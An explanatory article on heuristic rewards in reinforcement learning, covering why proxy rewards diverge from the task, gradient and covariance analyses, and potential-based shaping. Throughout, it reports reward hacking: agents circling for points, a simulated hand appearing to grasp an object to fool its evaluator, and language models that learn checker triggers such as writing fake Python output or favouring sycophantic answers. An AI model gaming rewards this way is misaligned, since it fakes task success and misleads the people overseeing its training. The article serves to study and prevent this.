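# Heuristic rewards in reinforcement learning: how they diverge from the task and when they stay aligned

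## Task rewards, heuristic rewards and how a policy learns from them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function scores what happened, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ideally the score measures exactly what the designer wants, but that measure is often unavailable, or so rarely positive that the program learns nothing from it. Designers then train on a heuristic reward instead, a signal that is easier to compute or arrives more often than success at the task. Divergence here means that further training raises the heuristic score but no longer improves performance on the task. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the heuristic and badly on the task.

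The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward finishing the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark on that basis. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

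The loop also earned more points than any normal completion of the course could, so circling was better than racing under that reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind survey of some 60 such cases, attributes the problem to how the task is specified rather than to the learning algorithm.

### States, policies and returns

At each time step the agent observes a state s (for the boat, roughly what is on the screen) and takes an action a (such as steering left). The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and is now nearly always a neural network. One sampled run of the policy is a rollout. For a language model, the state is the question plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is one whole answer.

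After each action the reward function returns a number. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, write r for the task reward and h for the heuristic reward, and define two totals:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

H(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ h(sₜ, aₜ) ]

J is the task return and H is the heuristic return. E is the average over rollouts of π. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps contributes about 0.13.

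The two totals can rank the same policies in opposite orders, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a racing boat hits one target every 20 steps and crosses the finish line at step 100, while a circling boat hits three targets every 20 steps forever. Let h give 1 per target and r give 1 for finishing. With γ = 0.98, the racing policy has H ≈ 1.7 and J ≈ 0.13, while the circling policy has H ≈ 6.0 and J = 0, so training on h favours circling.

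### The policy update

To learn from a rollout, the algorithm has to decide which actions deserve credit. The usual quantity is the advantage: how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from that state. An action that led to a return of 5 where the policy typically gets 3 has an advantage of 2, and one that led to 1 has an advantage of −2. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the update, the policy gradient:

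g = E[ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ]

Moving the network's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. Âₜ is the estimated advantage, and E averages over the sampled batch. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, and the change is larger when the advantage is larger in magnitude. The reward enters this formula only through Âₜ. If the designer computes advantages from h, the update increases H, and J rises with it only to the extent that h and r agree on the behaviour the policy samples.

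Two standard algorithms apply this update. PPO (proximal policy optimization), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, takes several gradient steps on each batch. It clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that pushing the ratio past those limits does not increase the objective. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, samples a group of answers to the same question. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

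Clipping improves performance considerably. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty on large updates. But clipping only restrains a single round of updates. Over many rounds, the policy can still change a great deal in whatever way increases the reward.

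GRPO is attractive because it doesn't need the second network, about as large as the policy, that PPO normally uses to predict average returns. It gets its baseline from the group instead, but this requires more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an answer's advantage in GRPO depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same question.

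### Why designers use a heuristic at all

This dependence on the other answers causes a problem when rewards are sparse. Suppose the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and k of the R answers to a question are correct. For the simplest version of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each correct answer an advantage of 1 − k/R and each wrong one −k/R. If two of eight answers are correct, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. If none are correct, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

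The probability that all K independent attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)^K, where p is the policy's chance of success per attempt. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that about 18.5% fail entirely at p = 0.1, 2.8% at p = 0.2 and 0.33% at p = 0.3. The same formula gives 85% at p = 0.01. The signal is therefore nearly absent on the problems where the policy has most to learn, though plentiful on those it already solves about half the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the low end of this range the dead zone, because no amount of sampling helps when p is exactly zero. Small models reach this zone quickly; *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that 83% of a one-billion-parameter Llama model's rollouts on a set of short programming exercises earned zero reward.

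The problem is older than language models, and more exploration doesn't always solve it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy environment of n bits in which each action flips one bit and the reward is −1 until the string matches a target. Above about 40 bits, there are more than a trillion possible strings, so a standard algorithm will in practice only ever receive a reward of −1. The standard algorithm tested in the paper got no further than 13 bits. A heuristic reward based on the number of bits still wrong makes the problem easy, because every flip then changes the reward.

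Evidence for using heuristics on real tasks comes from work like that of Lee and colleagues, who trained policies on 29 simulated robot tasks. Policies trained only on the heuristic reward generally did better at the task itself than those trained only on the task reward. But these heuristics came with the benchmarks and were heavily engineered. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried simple heuristics, based on the distance between an object and its goal, for pushing, sliding and lifting objects with a robot arm, and every one failed on every task. They suspected this was because the rewards differed a lot from the success condition, which was whether the object ended up within some radius of the goal, and because they penalized clumsy early attempts. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the object at all.

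Other methods deal with a sparse reward without changing it. Andrychowicz and colleagues replayed each failed run as if its end point had been the goal, which turns a failure at one task into a success at another. That solved the bit-flipping world up to 50 bits and the three arm tasks almost perfectly. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, trained language-model agents on software tasks that average about 84 turns. When a whole group of runs fails, a larger model writes a short corrective segment into one of them. The policy being trained then tries several times to finish the task, and it learns only from segments that led to at least one real success. Plain GRPO had improved their models by 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points across four combinations of model and benchmark, and the corrective segments added another 2.8 to 9.8. A designer with a trustworthy task reward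 should probably consider such methods before writing a heuristic, because they don't add a second objective for the policy to exploit. They do need either goals that can be swapped or a stronger model.

### Kinds of heuristic signal

| Signal | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress bonus | Movement towards a goal, or intermediate targets hit | Whether the run ever completes the task |
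| Exploration bonus | How new or unpredictable a situation is | Whether the novelty has any bearing on the task |
| Learned reward model | A network's estimate of which answer people would prefer | Whatever the human comparisons missed or the network misread |
| Step score | How sound each step of a chain of reasoning looks to a scoring model | Whether the steps lead to a correct answer |
| Self-generated reward | Agreement among a model's own answers, or its confidence | Whether the agreed or confident answer is true |

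The boat's points work as a progress bonus, and so does the reward in another case that Krakovna and colleagues collected. The designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues add that such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they take a particular mathematical form called potential-based shaping.

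Exploration bonuses often track the task, even though they look the least connected to it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) rewarded agents only for reaching situations that a prediction network got wrong, with no game score in training. In about 75% of 48 Atari games, the better variant still scored more points than random play. In Breakout, for example, each brick the ball removes makes the pattern of the wall less familiar. Losing the last life brings back the opening screen, which the network predicts well, so the agent gets little bonus. This agreement depends on the game's design, and in a few games, including Atlantis and IceHockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. An agent that controls a source of randomness, such as a television with a remote, can collect the bonus indefinitely without making progress on the task. Practitioners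 usually add the bonus to the task reward with a small weight, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still counts exploring reliably around such noise as an open problem.

A learned reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Its designers normally fit it to human comparisons so that the difference between two scores determines the probability that people prefer the first answer. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. This procedure doesn't force the network to base its score on quality. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds biases even in state-of-the-art reward models, including biases towards answers that agree with the user and towards the writing style of particular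 model families. The human comparisons can also be wrong. In one early experiment, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it.

Step scores assign rewards earlier in an answer. *DeepSeekMath* used a model to score the end of each reasoning step, then set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that followed. An outcome reward would have given the whole answer a single score. Self-generated rewards are the furthest removed from the task, since they need no outside judgement.

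### With and without a task reward in training

What a designer can do about divergence depends mostly on whether the training run has access to the task reward.

Sometimes a program can compute the task reward, and the only problem is that it is sparse. For example, a program can check whether a robot has reached the goal state. In all 29 tasks that Lee and colleagues used, both the task reward r and the heuristic reward h were available at every step. The designer can then train on a weighted sum, J + λH, and plot J throughout training to see whether a policy is getting worse at the task while improving on the heuristic. Choosing λ is difficult, and Lee and colleagues describe the search for it as tedious and expensive.

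In other runs nobody can compute the task reward, so the heuristic serves as a proxy reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) addresses this situation by replacing the reward function with people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Researchers can score the resulting agent with the true reward function if one exists, but the method is meant for tasks without one, where they can only judge by eye how well the agent satisfies the preferences.

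The distinction depends more on the training run than on the task. Whether a boat has finished a race is easy to record, but OpenAI trained on the game's score, so the points were a proxy, with no reward for finishing to balance them. Krakovna and colleagues describe the episode as a failure of reward shaping, which makes it sound more like the first situation than OpenAI's own account does. Software tests can also be hard to classify. They look like a task reward, but a test suite checks only some of what a specification requires, as Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

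Wahi treats the true reward as an idealisation and identifies divergence by a step at which the proxy return rises while the task return falls. A flat task return can be just as damaging. Wahi gives an example from a production system in which a prompt was being optimised, not a network's weights. A revision that copied an automated judge's favoured vocabulary raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Only a separate measurement of defects could reveal that. Where no task reward exists, such a measurement has to come from expert review or independently written tests, and Wahi asks researchers to state what theirs measures instead of treating it as an oracle.

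## How a policy update turns an error in the reward into behaviour

When a training run uses the heuristic reward h, each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the heuristic return H fastest. The task return J has its own direction of fastest increase, and what happens to J depends on the angle between the two. For one small step,

ΔJ ≈ η ∇J(θ) · ∇H(θ)

Here θ is the network's parameters and η is the step size. The dot is the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when the angle between them is below 90 degrees. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses this approximation to estimate how training on a proxy reward will change the reward of interest. The approximation implies that h can be useful without being close to r, as long as the two gradients point in roughly the same direction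 at the current parameters.

That agreement can end during training even if neither reward changes. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two losses (quantities to minimise) that depend on a single parameter, θ. The main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². Starting from θ = −20, minimising the auxiliary loss raises θ to 0 and cuts the main loss from 900 to 100. Between 0 and 10 the gradients point in opposite directions, so a step that reduces the auxiliary loss at θ = 5 increases the main loss. Du and colleagues warn that comparing gradients is a local test, so a conflict at one step doesn't prove that the auxiliary loss slows training overall.

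For a language model, it helps to think about answers instead of parameters. Ye and Benton approximate an update as changing each answer's probability in proportion to its current probability and its advantage on the heuristic, A_h(y):

Δπ(y) ≈ η π(y) A_h(y)

Multiplying by the task reward r(y) and summing over answers gives

ΔJ ≈ η Σ π(y) r(y) A_h(y) = η Cov(r, h)

So J rises when answers that score above average on h also tend to score above average on r. The covariance weights each answer by how often the policy currently gives it. If the policy almost never gives a badly mis-scored answer, that answer barely affects the covariance, and a check on the policy's current answers will probably miss it. But if its score is high, each update makes it more common and increases its weight.

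### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a question. A is correct, B is wrong and gets a low heuristic reward, and C is wrong but gets a high one because of how it is written.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward r | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heuristic reward h | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Starting probability π₀ | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Repeating the update above in many small steps takes the policy from π₀ to π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(s·h(y)), where s measures how much training has accumulated. (The same formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty, with a larger s for a weaker penalty.) Only A earns task reward, so J is the probability of A.

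| s | J = P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | H | Correlation of r and h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 3.3 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.20 | −0.94 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.42 | −1.00 |

H rises throughout, while J more than doubles and then falls below its starting value. J rises and then falls because the covariance in this example is P(A) × (1 − H). While B is common, the average score is below A's score of 1, so A has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. At about s = 3.3, the average reaches 1 and A's advantage is zero. After that, A scores below average, so each update makes it less likely, even though it is the correct answer and its score has not changed.

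The starting correlation of 0.95 gives little warning of this because it mostly reflects A and B, which make up 99% of the policy's answers. A designer who inspected 100 sampled answers would have a 37% chance of not seeing C. If C scored 1 instead of 1.5, the starting correlation would rise only to 0.98, but J would level off at 0.97 instead of falling towards zero. The long-run result depends on whether any wrong answer outscores the correct one, however rare that answer is at the start.

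In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive the same turning point, where the covariance of true and proxy reward is zero, for a method that samples several answers and favours high-scoring ones without retraining the model. They also state a theorem that the true reward can turn at most once under a wide class of such methods. This seems too strong. Take four answers with h = 0, 1, 2, 3 and r = 0, 1, 0, 1, and let their starting probabilities be proportional to 1, e⁻², e⁻⁸ and e⁻¹⁸. J is then 0.12, 0.79, 0.21 and 0.88 at s = 0, 4, 8 and 12. The second rise depends on an answer whose starting probability is about one in 75 million, so real training would probably never find it, but it shows that a single peak is not guaranteed. Still, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports that the true reward often rises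 and then falls as a policy optimises a proxy.

The number of updates needed to reach a given s depends on how much the heuristic's scores vary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time it takes for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount, for both the task reward and the proxy. The bound grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's initial answers, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy slowly if it gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy with more varied scores sometimes led to better performance than the true reward.

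### The same pattern in trained models

Ye and Benton observed the task reward rise and then fall in real training runs. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger model stood in for a human expert and supplied the task reward. A copy of the model being trained, prompted to grade answers, supplied the proxy reward. The two rewards were positively correlated at the start, but the task reward was falling within a few hundred steps. At the best checkpoint, training on the proxy had achieved 8% of the gain from training directly on the task reward in story writing, and 39% in research planning.

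In the same study, the correlation between the two sets of advantages fell during training. It tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise, as we would expect from the three-answer example. But in some later rounds the expert's scores fell while the correlation was still positive, so the covariance formula isn't a reliable guarantee even over short stretches of training. Estimating the correlation cleanly also took many samples, on the order of a thousand.

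One likely reason for the exceptions is that the formula treats each answer's probability as if it could change independently. In a neural network all answers share parameters, and the full inner product is a sum over pairs of answers:

∇J · ∇H = Σ π(y) π(y′) A_r(y) A_h(y′) [∇ log π(y) · ∇ log π(y′)]

The bracket measures how much making y′ more likely also makes y more likely. If it is large, a wrong reward for y′ changes how often the policy gives y. The same holds for answers to different questions, so the effect of a wrong reward depends on the rest of the batch.

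### Why some errors cancel across a batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied this effect in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by asking why majority-vote rewards work. In this training, the policy answers a maths question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. No one supplies the correct answer. For their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the most common answer was right on only about a third of training questions. If each question taught the model to give that question's most common answer, most questions would teach it a wrong answer.

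Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own label has very little influence on what the model learns about that question. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first batch of the 4-billion-parameter run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them, to a first-order approximation.

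To see when a batch outvotes its errors, they compare the majority-vote update G_h with the update G_r that true labels would have given on the same answers:

G_h = (1 − β) G_r + E⊥

The shrinkage β is the fraction of the intended step that is missing from the heuristic's update, and it acts roughly like a lower learning rate. The misdirection E⊥ is the part of the update at right angles to G_r, and only this part changes the direction in which the policy learns. If β = 0.2 and E⊥ is 0.3 times as long as G_r, the policy moves 80% of the intended distance and also drifts sideways by 30% of it.

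Whether the drift survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add. If 256 error vectors of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 16, the square root of 256. If they all point the same way, the sum has a length of 256. For a batch of B questions, of which a fraction ε have wrong labels, Wilson and colleagues derive the length R of the misdirection relative to the true update:

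R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of the error and the true gradient for one question. The coherence ρ_e is the average alignment between the errors of different questions, and ρ_g is the same quantity for the true gradients. If ρ_e is zero, R goes to zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate, but if ρ_e is positive, R never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), however large the batch.

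Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong, that errors have the same length as true gradients, and that ρ_g is 0.022. If the errors are incoherent, R is 0.21 for a batch of 256 and 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If they are as coherent as the true gradients, R is 0.35 for the smaller batch and 0.30 for the larger one.

Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 for true gradients in the 4-billion-parameter model on questions where the majority was right, and 0.0066 on questions where it was wrong. The alignment between majority-vote errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about the same as for a random reward. In the three models they tested for this, the true signal exceeded the question-specific part of the gradient once batches reached roughly 40 to 70 questions, well below the 256 they trained with.

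Random label errors are the simplest case. If each true label flips independently with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε)G_r, which has the same direction as G_r but is shorter. At 20% flips it is 60% as long, and at 50% it is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, gives the general factor as 1 minus the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects correct ones. This assumes that the errors depend only on whether an answer is correct.

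### Comparing rewards on the same answers

Wilson and colleagues tested the account by scoring the same answers with many different rewards. They recorded a compressed gradient for each answer. They could then reweight these gradients by any reward's advantages to get the update that reward would produce, without generating new text.

Plain cosines between updates would have been misleading, because most of a gradient is specific to its question. Even two updates from true labels, on separate halves of the questions, had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 across the five models in the study. The authors therefore corrected for this:

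c = X / √(Y · Z)

X is the cosine between the heuristic update on one half of the questions and the true-label update on the other half. Y is the cosine between the true-label updates on the two halves, and Z is the cosine between the heuristic updates on the two halves. The result estimates the cosine between the heuristic and true-label updates that a very large batch would give. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The main comparison used Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any training, with 636 questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers.

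| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with the true-label update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, more of them flipped by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by the model's certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Learned reward model | not defined | 0.982 |
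| Confidence | not defined | 0.902 |
| Confidence, controlling for length | not defined | 0.969 |
| Response length | not defined | −0.415 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The length rule flipped the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. It therefore favoured short answers on every question, so its errors added up instead of cancelling. The update was about 73 degrees from the true one. With 31% of labels flipped, it pointed slightly away from the task.

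Majority vote did as well as random flips, and its corrected cosine was 1 within error on all five Qwen and Llama models. But majority vote is a milder test of robustness than it appears. When the majority label is wrong, most wrong answers still correctly receive 0 because they don't match it, so only 7.5% of individual rewards were wrong.

The learned reward model and the confidence reward each favour certain kinds of answer on every question. The reward model's deviation was small, about 11 degrees, but too large to be sampling error. The confidence reward, a published method called INTUITOR, varied much more between policies. Without the length control, its cosine was 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. With the control, it was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. Results for a confidence reward on one model are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on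 another.

These rewards can't be ranked by coherence alone, because the size of the errors also matters, as the formula for R shows. The reward model's errors had the highest coherence in the comparison, 0.054, yet its update was close to the true one. Response length had a coherence of 0.014, and its update pointed the wrong way. The corrected cosine is more informative for a designer, but computing it requires true labels for at least a few hundred questions.

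The cosine is also measured at only one point in training. The three-answer policy started with a correlation of 0.95 and ended up almost always wrong, so a cosine of 0.98 at the start is weak evidence about a long run with a reward model. Majority vote is the only heuristic in the table that Wilson and colleagues followed through training.

### From one update to a whole run

That test compared two training runs of Qwen3-4B-Base from the same starting point, one with true labels and one with majority votes. Each step used the same 256 questions in both runs, with 16 answers to each. After 20 steps, the majority-vote errors were still incoherent across questions. The majority-vote update delivered 98% of the true step and was 14 degrees away from the true update on the same batch. At step 10, the gradients were much noisier even with true labels, an anomaly that remains unexplained.

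The labels had to come from the current policy. Relabelling the answers at step 20 with the starting model's majority votes gave labels that were nearly as accurate (right on 33% of questions, against 35% for the current policy's labels) but produced only 63% of the true step.

Training on true labels still gave better results than training on majority votes. Both policies were tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 64 answers per problem. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 percentage points with majority votes and by 26 with true labels. The accuracy of the most common answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes, and to 84.5% with true labels. So majority voting mostly made the model more consistent, although it did correct some mistakes. Of 66 hard problems where the model's majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority afterwards,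 about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Neither run had trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

Small errors that build up over many steps may explain part of the gap. Errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for true gradients. That is low, but it was enough for the errors to accumulate slightly faster than a random walk over the nine steps measured. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly close the gap, which suggests the misdirection within each step isn't the main cause.

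These training results come from only one model, with two runs per reward and at most 26 steps, and majority-vote training can collapse in longer runs. Qwen models improve on maths even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness, so a success with one of them is weaker evidence that the reward works. The gradient measurements cover more models, but they use raw gradients, which the optimiser in a real run rescales before applying.

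### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied longer runs by adding known errors to a checker. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, so a program could always compute the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. With a perfect checker, the Qwen model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the model still reached 82.2%.

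Errors tied to a particular word were much worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped at 64.3%, and the policy opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the policy wrote something resembling a Python program and made up the program's output.

The "python" answers correspond to answer C. A genuine attempt at the sum earns a reward only when the arithmetic is right, while a fake program earns one every time. When the checker accepted the trigger only half the time, the policy no longer exploited it, probably because genuine attempts then earned more reward on average.

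Egashira and colleagues measure how dangerous a trigger is by its conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. They trained one OLMo model for each of 51 three-word phrases. The outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how common the phrase was at the start:

| Trigger phrase | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
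| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

"Reason step by" appears in the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign as "Reason step by", but it was rarer, and the policy learned to answer correctly without it. Phrases that tended to accompany correct work led to a plateau because almost every answer soon earned a reward, which left little to learn from.

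Another experiment in the same paper supports the idea that errors are worse when they share a direction. A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value led to a plateau. A checker that accepted errors on only one side produced worse results, especially for OLMo, even though it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers. The paper suggests that the one-sided checker pushed the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

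A shared rule isn't always harmful, though. Egashira and colleagues accepted any wrong answer whose length fell within a set range, and this only delayed most runs, whereas the length rule in the gradient study nearly eliminated the true direction. This is probably because a policy can easily learn to write shorter answers but not to hit a particular length. The rule in the gradient study also took rewards away from long correct answers.

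Rejecting correct answers usually did less damage than accepting wrong ones, even at extreme rates. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but they find limits to how much random noise a policy can tolerate. In one experiment they cite, by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where the simple formula predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the Qwen result may not be typical of other models.

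Some of the strongest claims of robustness to wrong labels came from faulty data. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training labels described in earlier work as 100% wrong included correct ones. After they removed these, training on wrong labels gave results 8–10% worse than training on clean data across maths benchmarks. Human annotation errors in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5–12%. The wrong maths labels came from the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the drop grew steadily with the share of these labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

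## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A progress bonus is dangerous when a policy can collect it more than once, as with the targets in the boat race. For example, an agent might start at S, one step from a waypoint W. From W it can step to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, or back to S. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for entering W. With γ = 0.99, a policy that goes back and forth between S and W collects bonuses worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50. A policy that goes straight to the goal gets one bonus and then the 10, for a return of 10.9, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

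Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the agent was rewarded for moving closer to the goal, not for arriving, and it learned to ride in circles indefinitely. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the part that led away.

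The obvious fix is to penalize the policy for leaving W by as much as it was rewarded for entering, so that going back and forth gains nothing. Potential-based shaping sets the penalty to balance the reward exactly, accounting for the discount factor.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number. It can be any function, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the shaping reward

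F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the policy trains on r + F. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policies under r + F are exactly the best policies under r. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short version of the proof for a single rollout through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

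Every potential between the first and last states appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, as long as Φ is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which preserves the full ranking of policies.

For the waypoint, we can set Φ(W) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Entering W now gives a reward of 0.99. Going back to S gives −1 one step later, which is discounted to −0.99, so the total reward for the lap is zero.

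| Policy | Return with a bonus of 1 at W | Return with the potential | Task return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back and forth | 50.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight to the goal | 10.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

If the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ, each lap gains 1 and loses only 0.99, for a net gain of 0.01. That is harmless here, but with Φ(W) = 100 the net gain is 1 per lap, and going back and forth is again worth 50 against 10.9.

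The potential form is also necessary, but only in the sense that no other form is safe in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this by constructing environments in which bonuses of other forms change the best policy. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment. Grześ gives the example of a bonus whose expected value is the same for every state and action, which adds the same constant to every policy's return in an endless task. But a designer has to know the transition probabilities to check for this property.

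*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) goes further and characterises every change to a reward that preserves the best policies. This set of changes is larger because the ranking of the other policies can change. For example, lowering the reward for an action that no best policy ever takes leaves the best policies unchanged.

### Conditions that are easy to miss

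The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best when rollouts end in states with different potentials. Grześ describes a state with two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Leaving out the potential of the current state, which is the same for both, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The exit with no reward therefore has the higher shaped reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

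Setting the shaping reward on the last step to zero, as was suggested earlier, doesn't work, because the sum of shaping rewards then ends with the potential of the state just before the exit, which the policy can exploit. The potential of the final state has to be zero instead, so that the last step cancels everything the policy has gained from potentials on the way.

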